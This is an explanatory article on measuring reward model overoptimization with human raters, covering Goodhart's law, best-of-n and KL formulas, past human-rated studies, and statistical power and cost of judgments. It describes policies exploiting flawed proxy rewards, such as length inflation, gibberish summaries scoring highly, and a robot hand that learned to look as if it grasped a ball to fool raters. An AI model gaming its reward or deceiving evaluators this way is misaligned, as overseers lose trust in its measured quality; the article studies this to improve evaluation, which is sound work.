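# Measuring reward model overoptimization with human raters: cost, statistical power and study design

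## What is an overoptimization curve, and why was it measured without people?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's judgments of sample answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model only approximates what people think. At first, answers improve as their scores rise, but past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The overoptimization curve plots true quality against the amount of optimization, so it rises, peaks and falls.

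The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from a flaw in the measure and differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimized model really has improved at what the reward model measures.

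The best-known formulas for the curve come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its quality scores came from a large reward model that stood in for human raters. Explaining that choice and its drawbacks first requires describing the parts of the training process.

### Preference comparisons and the proxy reward model

The raw material is a comparison. In the experiments that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. A reward model takes the post and one summary and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the other one, on the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

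P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The trained model is called the proxy reward model, and the language model that developers then optimize against it is called the policy. The gold standard is whatever a study treats as true quality.

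Reward models can misjudge quality because of length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. Where the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model in that test scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) optimized a policy against a learned reward model on a set of long-form questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward also rose, but when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, they found that only 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the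 policy trained on the learned reward. Language models simulated the annotators in those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also favour long answers.

A preference for length is partly justified, since longer answers often do contain more. Gao and colleagues use this preference to explain why the curve turns down. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model will score an answer higher for every added sentence, even far beyond the length at which readers stop benefiting. Optimization then leads the policy to write answers that long. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the same problem as distribution shift, because the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers but has to score answers that resemble them less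 and less as training goes on.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the distance between policies

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Gao and colleagues give an example for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the selected response was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold standard. With a hundred draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold standard. But with 30,000 draws, it was a remark about potholes, which had the highest gold score of all the responses listed. Because results for a single prompt are erratic, the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

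Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the early work) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats for many steps. Each policy saved along the way, or each value of n, is called a checkpoint and gives one point on the curve.

The horizontal axis needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the starting policy. For responses y that the optimized policy π writes, it is the average of

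log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where π₀ is the starting policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. At 1 nat, the optimized policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under it as under the starting policy (in the geometric mean). Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of its square root, d = √KL.

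For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible responses by proxy score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random draw from the starting policy is uniform in u. The best of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u over such best-of-n draws is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the density is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

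| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Distance grows very slowly with n. Sixty times as many draws take the policy from a d of 2.43 to 3.16.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The argument above treats responses as a continuum with no ties, an assumption that fails when a policy has only a few likely responses. In the paper's example, a model has two equally probable outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long answers but may not be true of one-word answers.

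KL also doesn't work as a common scale for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later replicated the work with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They stopped best-of-n at 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, while some of their reinforcement learning runs went past 150 nats. A curve for one method is therefore little help in predicting the KL at which the other will peak.

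### The synthetic gold standard

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following project, as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the ground truth. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The researchers always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization. They normalized the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the scores had a variance of one.

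The size gap between the gold and proxy models is deliberate. Coste and colleagues say it imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully. The deterministic labels are less realistic. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, and saw noisier results. Coste and colleagues noted that human annotators typically agree with one another 60–75% of the time, and added a condition in which they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons.

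A gold model can score far more responses than human raters could, and it always gives the same response the same score. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million answers in total, and scored them with both proxy and gold models, in roughly 700 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues settled on both formulas by trying candidates against their data. For best-of-n, the gold score R follows

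R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the methods. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, or the gain in gold quality per unit of distance at the start, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The curve peaks where the derivative a − 2bd is zero, which is at d = a/(2b), or a KL of a²/(4b²). The height there is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as a/2b, which is the location of the peak, not its height.) The curve returns to the starting policy's quality at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL.

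For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its height is b·e^(a/b − 1). The coefficient a is the gold score at d = 1, where log d is zero. The descent after the peak is slower, and the curve returns to zero only at e times the peak distance (about 2.7 times). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold near the origin.

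They also interpret the coefficients. If a proxy equalled true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would select for lucky noise. If quality and noise had equal variances, half of the proxy's gain would be real. Noise of this kind lowers the slope, and so affects a, but it can never turn the curve downward. They associate the downturn with b and with proxies that fail outside their training data, as in the case of length. They did not test this interpretation separately, but they did measure b, which falls smoothly as the proxy grows. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a fit every proxy size, so a larger proxy moved the peak outward only by lowering b.

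The numbers in this example are hypothetical and only illustrate the scale of the effect. Human studies usually report a win rate, the share of judgments that prefer one policy to another, and the margin is that share minus one half. Suppose the margin of a best-of-n policy over its starting policy is d(0.15 − 0.0375d). The win rate peaks at 65% when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. It is 59.6% with 4 draws, 64.3% with 1,000 and 59.9% with 60,000. The win rate therefore falls by about five percentage points between 147 and 60,000 draws, but by less than one point between 147 and 1,000.

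### Why Gao and colleagues left people out

Differences of that size are one of three reasons Gao and colleagues give for avoiding human labels. The second is that a preference probability is an average over individual verdicts, so one accurate estimate takes many verdicts, and more when the effects are small. The third is that fitting a scaling law takes many estimates, because each curve needs several distances and every proxy size and amount of training data needs a new curve. The total number of verdicts is therefore the number per estimate multiplied by the number of estimates. Gao and colleagues don't quantify these demands, and human-rated curves already existed by then (Stiennon and colleagues had published one in 2020), but their explanation seems plausible.

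"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says that its synthetic setting might not transfer to the real one, and suggests correlation between reward models as a possible cause. The gold and proxy models both used the GPT-3 architecture. If both overrate the same bad answers, the gold score will miss part of a decline that people would notice, and the true peak could come earlier than the formula predicts.

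Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent, and optimization can exploit this. They cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The setup omits this gap because it treats the gold score as true by definition. Replacing the gold model with human raters would resolve the concern about correlated models, but it would not by itself close this gap, because raters can also be fooled.

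The models from 2022 are outdated, but researchers still use the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model in place of human evaluation. Wang, Du and colleagues define true quality as the average of two gold reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). Raychev, Lile and Rafailov use a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), and caution that it is not an independently established measure of human writing quality.

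## What have human-rated curves shown so far?

At least four published studies have had people rate language models at several levels of optimization. Three appeared before Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas and had more modest aims, such as checking how far a reward model could be trusted or comparing training methods. The ratings are strong evidence that moderate optimization improves quality as people judge it. Two studies also report a decline with further optimization, but the ratings locate the peak only roughly and cannot support a formula.

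### How the studies collected ratings

Stiennon and colleagues obtained their curve by training several policies against the same reward model. During reinforcement learning, each policy received the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

reward = r − β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

A smaller β penalizes distance less, so the policy moves further. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

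*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) relied mainly on best-of-n, with n = 4, 16 and 64. The system was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quoted sources. Its starting policy had learned by imitating people who did the same task. The researchers measured the benefit of best-of-n by having contractors compare the selected answers with ordinary answers from the starting policy.

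Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saved snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant during reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates between pairs of models into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. A lead of Δ points corresponds to a win rate of

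1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. Elo scores put every snapshot on one scale, even if crowdworkers never compared some of the pairs directly. This works only if a single number can describe each model's quality, an assumption that reward models also make.

A policy's win rate depends strongly on what it is compared with. Contractors preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the starting policy's answers 68% of the time, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison also used new contractors and much shorter instructions. Win rates against human-written summaries and win rates against the starting policy therefore don't belong on the same axis.

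Using the starting policy as the baseline saves researchers from measuring the curve's height at d = 0, because the policy's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. They would have to estimate that height if they used human-written references instead.

### Evidence for a rise

The 68% win rate for best-of-64 is the easiest result to assess. Nakano and colleagues plot a band of one standard error but do not give the number of judgments behind it. The number hardly matters here, because if there were only 50 independent judgments, the standard error would be 6.6 percentage points and 68% would still be 2.7 standard errors above an even split. The number matters more for their reinforcement learning policy, which won 58% of comparisons with the same starting policy. With 50 judgments, that result would be only 1.1 standard errors above 50%.

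Stiennon and colleagues report that light optimization improved summaries according to their labellers. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, produced summaries that labellers preferred to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

Some of this advantage came from length, because the optimized policies wrote longer summaries than the references. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from the policy and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. After this adjustment, the preference for their human-feedback policies dropped by about 5%, but labellers still favoured the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time.

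Bai and colleagues also found that their assistants improved significantly during training. They compared two training runs that used the same settings and whose reward models had learned from equally large sets of comparisons. One set held about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other held about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, best-of-n sampling, and policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the responses from the run with the mixed data. A human-rated curve is therefore specific to its proxy, and even two proxies trained on equal amounts of data can produce different curves.

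### Evidence for a fall

The summarization experiment gives the most direct evidence of a decline in quality. As optimization continued, human preference fell behind the reward model's prediction, and Stiennon and colleagues report that the two eventually became anti-correlated, with higher proxy scores going with lower human ratings. This is overoptimization because quality fell rather than just improving more slowly.

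Their examples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats, or a d of about 15.8. When a Reddit user wrote that he would like to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Many other summaries followed the same template, with a string of question marks in the middle and a misspelled plea for help at the end. The researchers note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

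The text is so bad that the fall is credible even without a sample size. But the examples only show what happened at an extreme, and the same gibberish could result from a gradual decline starting at 20 nats or a sudden collapse at 200 nats.

The best-of-n results are less clear. Stiennon and colleagues went up to n = 2,048 with three reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic metric that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and substantially lower with ROUGE than with the reward models, and it seemed to deteriorate much faster under heavy optimization. They don't make clear how far quality fell, if at all, with the reward models.

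The limited range may explain this, since even 2,048 draws give only 6.6 nats. In the running example from the previous section, the win rate at that point is 63.8%, 1.2 percentage points below the peak. Human ratings of such a curve could easily look like a plateau. The WebGPT experiment stopped at 64 draws (3.2 nats), before the example's peak at 147 draws. Nakano and colleagues report no decline, but this is little evidence of what would have happened beyond 64 draws. They expected their model-based prediction of human preference to become too optimistic with enough draws.

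Bai and colleagues found that Elo scores from crowdworkers did not match the scores that the reward model predicted. They attribute a significant part of this apparent failure to the distribution shift described in the previous section. Such a mismatch is a warning sign, but it does not show that quality fell, because quality can rise by less than the reward model predicts.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one of the models. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model not used for optimization giving lower scores to the heavily optimized policies. No people rated the policies in this test, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may share failures. They describe crowdworker comparisons of successive snapshots as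 a rigorous but potentially slow and expensive way to study the problem.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, provides a second example of a human-rated decline. When people supplied both the training preferences and the final ratings, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. Simulated annotators whose judgments were deliberately varied reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt, which produced little variation, did not, and would have wrongly suggested that further optimization was safe. The simulated decline depended on how the researchers modelled disagreement and error among annotators, which is a reason to check synthetic curves against human ratings.

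### Sample sizes and noise

The table summarizes the measurements from the three earlier studies. "Not given" means the researchers do not state a number with the result. Readers may be able to estimate the number of checkpoints from the plots, but not the number of judgments per checkpoint.

| Study and method | Checkpoints | Judgments per checkpoint | Baseline | Error bars | Does a fall exceed the noise? |
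|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | A range of KL penalties; number not given | Not given | Human-written reference summaries | One standard error | Fall reported, without its size or a statistical test |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best-of-n | Up to n = 2,048; number not given | Not given | Reference summaries, the paper's usual baseline | One standard error | Peak reported for ROUGE; unclear for reward models |
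| Nakano and colleagues, best-of-n | Up to n = 64 | Not given | Starting policy | One standard error | No fall reported |
| Nakano and colleagues, reinforcement learning | One 175-billion-parameter policy | Not given | Starting policy | One standard error | A single checkpoint cannot show a fall |
| Bai and colleagues, training progress | Snapshots from two runs; number not given | Not given | Initial snapshot | Not described | No fall reported |
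| Bai and colleagues, controlled comparison | Snapshots from two runs; number not given | Not given | Not stated | Not described | No fall reported |

Error bars of one standard error can make a difference look more certain than it is. Suppose two checkpoints have equally long bars that just touch. The gap between their scores is twice the standard error of either score. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times that of each score, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. To show that quality has fallen, a study needs to report the difference between the checkpoints and the uncertainty in that difference.

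Comparison counts given elsewhere in a paper may not be the sample sizes missing from its curve. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, list 981, 215 and 208 comparisons between the references and three PPO policies, which had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. They had optimized these policies against the same early reward model as in the overoptimization experiment, but the list describes the training data for a later reward model, and they do not say that these judgments produced the curve. If a checkpoint did have 208 judgments, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

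The total number of comparisons in the study by Bai and colleagues would also need careful interpretation. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, and the crowdworker continued from the response they had chosen. Judgments from one conversation share a rater, a topic and a history, so four of them usually carry less information than four from separate conversations. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, so early and late measurements may not be directly comparable.

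The more recent studies in the previous section do not fill these gaps, because their gold standards are models. Raychev and colleagues came closest to human data with their model of Reddit votes, but people had cast those votes on existing posts, so only the model could score the new text that an optimized policy wrote. These studies all concern text and are a small part of the literature, so a denser human-rated curve may exist elsewhere, for example in image generation.

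### What the ratings imply about the peak

The summarization results place the peak only within a very wide range. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a KL divergence of 18 nats, and labellers preferred its summaries to the references. The policy that wrote gibberish was at 250 nats. If both policies were on the same curve, quality would have fallen from good to very poor somewhere in that nearly fourteenfold range. The peak could still be below 18 nats, because a policy past the peak can still beat the references.

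The two policies belong to different curves. The researchers optimized the gibberish-writing policy against an earlier reward model. The later model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies optimized against its predecessor. This extra data probably made the later model harder to exploit, which may have moved the peak outward.

The KL divergence on the axis also covers more than the text people read. It describes the policy's full distribution of possible summaries, but labellers saw only one summary for each post. In the final evaluations, every model generated that summary at temperature zero, which means always choosing the most probable next token.

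The WebGPT experiments show why KL is a poor common scale for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 reached a 68% win rate at about 3.2 nats. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning at about 12 nats, where the win rate was only 58%. They chose that stopping point after comparing a couple of KL budgets with human evaluations, but they do not report the win rate for each.

The average proxy score may be a better scale for comparing best-of-n and PPO than distance from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy score as similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. They don't show the data for this finding. If it holds more widely, researchers could use best-of-n ratings to predict roughly the proxy score at which people would start to notice a decline in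 a PPO policy.

### Why the ratings do not determine a formula

The WebGPT result can illustrate how little a single accurate point reveals about the rest of a curve. A 68% win rate is a margin of 0.18, and 64 draws correspond to d = 1.78. If the margin followed the best-of-n formula, d(a − bd), the coefficients would have to satisfy

a − 1.78b = 0.101

Many pairs of coefficients satisfy this equation. If b = 0, quality rises in a straight line and never peaks, whereas if b = 0.05, it peaks at about 100 draws. The table shows the win rates each choice would imply. Only the 68% is a published measurement, and the rest are calculations.

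| n | Win rate with b = 0 | Win rate with b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| 16 | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| 64 | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 74.6% | 66.7% |

Ratings at 4 and 16 draws could help choose between these curves, but the win rates there differ by only three or four percentage points. The gap grows to about eight percentage points at 1,000 draws, which is far more draws than Nakano and colleagues tested. Even a precise estimate of b is meaningful only if the formula is correct. The formula has two free coefficients and can fit any two data points beyond the origin exactly, so testing it requires at least a third data point.

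Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose approximately in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They suggest that a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters KL in proportion to the square of that size. The best-of-n formula, which starts as a straight line, would fit this relationship better than the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite initial slope. But the rewards came from reward models, so the relationship does not establish how quality rises as judged by human raters.

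## How many judgments does one point need, and what do they cost?

Researchers record a pairwise judgment as 1 if the rater prefers the policy being tested and 0 if the rater prefers the other one. If the true win rate is p, a single judgment has a variance of p(1 − p), and the win rate from n independent judgments has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When raters are split nearly evenly between two responses, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of judgments. That is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and 0.5 points for 10,000, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many judgments.

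### The sample-size rule

Suppose researchers want to show that raters prefer one policy to another. A test at the 5% significance level counts a difference as real if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The true win rate has to lie beyond that threshold, or the observed one will often fall short by chance. For 90% power it has to lie 1.28 standard errors beyond. The margin must therefore equal 3.24 standard errors, or 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives

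n = 2.63/margin²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the rule in this form, although the statistics behind it are much older. Accepting 80% power lowers the constant to 1.96. The table gives calculated values.

| Margin | Win rate | Judgments for 90% power | Judgments for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,050 | 785 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 6,570 | 4,910 |
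| 0.01 | 51% | 26,300 | 19,600 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates power with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. That is also the win rate at the peak of the running example. A study with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 25 judgments, the better system needs at least 18 votes for an exact test to find a significant preference for it, so any such result would show a win rate of 72% or more.

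The rule counts only decisive judgments. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4%, which rose to 21.1% where the margin was 0.10 or less. At the higher rate, collecting 1,050 decisive judgments takes about 1,330 judgments in total. Counting a tie as half a win for each side doesn't reduce that total near an even split, because it shrinks the margin as well as the variance.

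Testing several checkpoints raises the requirement further, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for all the pairwise comparisons in an analysis. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the tests. If researchers compare one checkpoint with nine others, this raises the constant from 2.63 to about 4.1.

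### Direct comparisons and comparisons through a baseline

Researchers can compare checkpoints A and B directly by showing raters a response from each. They can also compare each checkpoint with a baseline, such as the starting policy, and subtract one win rate from the other.

With N judgments in total, a direct comparison gives a win rate with a variance of about 1/(4N). In the baseline design, each checkpoint gets only N/2 judgments, so each win rate has a variance of 1/(2N) and the difference between them has a variance of 1/N. This is four times the variance of the direct comparison, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about four times as many judgments in total.

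The two designs measure a difference of the same size only if all preferences follow one quality scale, as in the formula that reward models use. Under that formula, a small score lead of Δ adds Δ/4 to the win rate, whether raters compare the two checkpoints directly or compare each with a third policy of similar quality. But raters may notice an error in B's answer when they see it beside A's and overlook it beside a much weaker one, in which case the direct margin would differ from the difference in baseline win rates.

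Rating both checkpoints on the same prompts recovers part of the loss. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this reduces the variance of the difference in proportion to the covariance between the two models' scores. In one example, both sets of scores have variance 1/12 and correlation 0.5. Miller puts the reduction at a third, but these values give a half (from 1/6 to 1/12). The benefit is smaller for single human judgments, because much of their variance does not come from the prompt. If prompts account for a fifth of that variance and affect both checkpoints equally, the baseline design needs 3.2 times as many judgments as the direct one.

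### The fall in the running example

In the running example, about 117 judgments are enough to show that the policy at the peak beats the starting policy. Showing that quality later falls takes far more. The table compares the peak, at 147 draws, with two later checkpoints. It uses the gap between two win rates as the margin in a direct comparison.

| Checkpoint compared with the peak | Gap in win rate | Direct judgments | Judgments through the starting policy |
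|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000 | 0.7 points | 54,000 | 200,000 |
| n = 60,000 | 5.1 points | 1,000 | 3,800 |

If preferences follow the logistic formula exactly, the direct margins are slightly larger than these gaps, and the direct comparisons take about 45,000 and 900 judgments. That correction is small compared with the difference between the rows. Because the curve is flat at its peak, the gap grows with the square of the distance from the peak, and the number of judgments needed falls with the fourth power of that distance. The checkpoint at 60,000 draws is 2.7 times as far from the peak in d as the one at 1,000 draws, so measuring its gap takes about 1/53 as many judgments.

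These figures assume that the researchers already know where the peak is, which takes further judgments to find out.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a gap this small. The researchers collected more than 120,000 pairwise judgments of seven text-to-speech systems from over 1,900 raters. Two of the systems were about 5.5 points apart on an Elo-like scale, and the researchers ranked them as tied, although each had been in more than 33,000 comparisons. On the usual Elo conversion, a 5.5-point lead is a win rate about 0.008 above one half, which would take roughly 43,000 direct judgments between the two systems to detect.

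### Why judgments are not independent

All of these numbers assume independent judgments. Shared prompts and raters break that assumption, as in the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, and can make the standard error much larger. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 answers carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. People did not judge those answers, but the same calculation works for human judgments that share a prompt or a rater.

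For a study with P prompts, R raters and N judgments, spread evenly, the variance of the win rate is approximately

V_prompt/P + V_rater/R + V_rest/N

V_prompt measures how much the true preference between two policies varies from prompt to prompt. V_rater measures how much raters differ in their overall preference between the policies. V_rest covers everything else, including lapses of attention and a rater's particular reaction to one pair of responses. When judgments are split almost evenly between the two policies, the three components add up to about 0.25.

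Suppose, hypothetically, that V_prompt is 0.05, V_rest is 0.20 and raters do not differ. The table compares collecting more ratings on the same 200 prompts with using a new prompt for every judgment.

| Ratings per prompt | Total judgments | Standard error with 200 prompts | Standard error with a new prompt each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 600 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
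| 10 | 2,000 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

With 200 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 1.58 points however many ratings each prompt gets, so the ratings give at most the precision of one judgment on each of 1,000 different prompts. Detecting the 0.7-point gap in the running example would require at least 10,800 distinct prompts.

Miller works through a similar case in which questions account for a third of the variance and a model answers each question several times. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve it.

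This limit exists because the prompts are a sample from a larger population. If researchers cared only about the 200 prompts in their test, V_prompt would not count toward the error, and extra ratings would keep reducing it. But a scaling law that holds for only one set of prompts is of little use.

### Too few raters

A study can also have too few raters. Card and colleagues estimated variance components from large sets of human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their high-variance setting, the rated difference between two models had a standard deviation of 0.11 across raters and 0.14 across items, and the remaining noise had a standard deviation of 0.26. The table uses these values in the corresponding formula for a design in which every rater scores every item from both models.

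| Raters | Items | Ratings per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.064 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.025 |

With three raters and 100 items, differences between raters make up 86% of the variance, so using ten times as many items hardly helps. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference, and found that they typically used three ratings per item and 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, three raters and 100 items gave too little power in this setting unless the difference was 0.2 or more.

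Card and colleagues specifically recommend more workers per item. This is consistent with the previous table because every worker in their simulations rates every item, so more workers per item also means more workers in total. A study can get the same protection by using many raters and giving each prompt to only one of them.

Pairwise judgments remove one source of variation between raters, since a generous rater is generous to both responses. But a rater who likes long answers will consistently favour the more optimized policy if it writes longer answers. If raters' overall preferences between two checkpoints have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting the gap of 0.7 points takes at least 540 raters, however many judgments each makes. Detecting the gap of 5.1 points takes at least 11 raters.

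### More items or more raters?

Recent work gives different answers for different tasks. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's result that, for binary comparisons and under particular assumptions, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studied how crowdworkers can check explanations of a neural network's internal units, one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets.

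By contrast, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that a larger budget is needed when the analysis accounts for individual raters' behaviour across items. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings. People disagree persistently about safety and toxicity, so a study of those judgments needs many raters to capture the spread of opinion. An overoptimization curve needs only an average, so one or two ratings per prompt is a more sensible starting point, provided many different people supply them.

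Anand and colleagues measured how many raters and sentences they needed to get a stable ranking of speech systems. Between 100 and 200 raters were usually enough. With 200 raters, comparisons of five or seven systems needed about 1,000 sentences. The order became stable before the scores became precise, and the win rates of the seven systems ranged from 19% to 70%. Neighbouring checkpoints on a curve are likely to have much closer win rates, so these rater and sentence counts are better read as a minimum.

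### How large are margins in practice?

Lee's January 2026 preprint mainly uses data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter their own prompts and vote between the answers of two models. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee writes in the introduction that such margins imply at least 500 judgments for 90% power. But by Lee's own rule, a margin of 0.10 needs 263 judgments, and about 500 are needed at a margin of 0.072, the median of the six pairs.

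Most of the pairs were easy to separate. The median margin across all 34 was 0.321, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Lee attributes this to selection, because pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. Two checkpoints from the same optimization run will usually be harder to tell apart than two different chatbots, so the Arena figures probably understate how hard it is to measure an overoptimization curve.

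Lee compares the Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of curated prompts, and concludes that curation produces larger margins by reducing variation between prompts. The evidence for this is mixed.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| 10th percentile of margins | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
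| Median test statistic in samples of 50 judgments | 3.87 | 6.56 |

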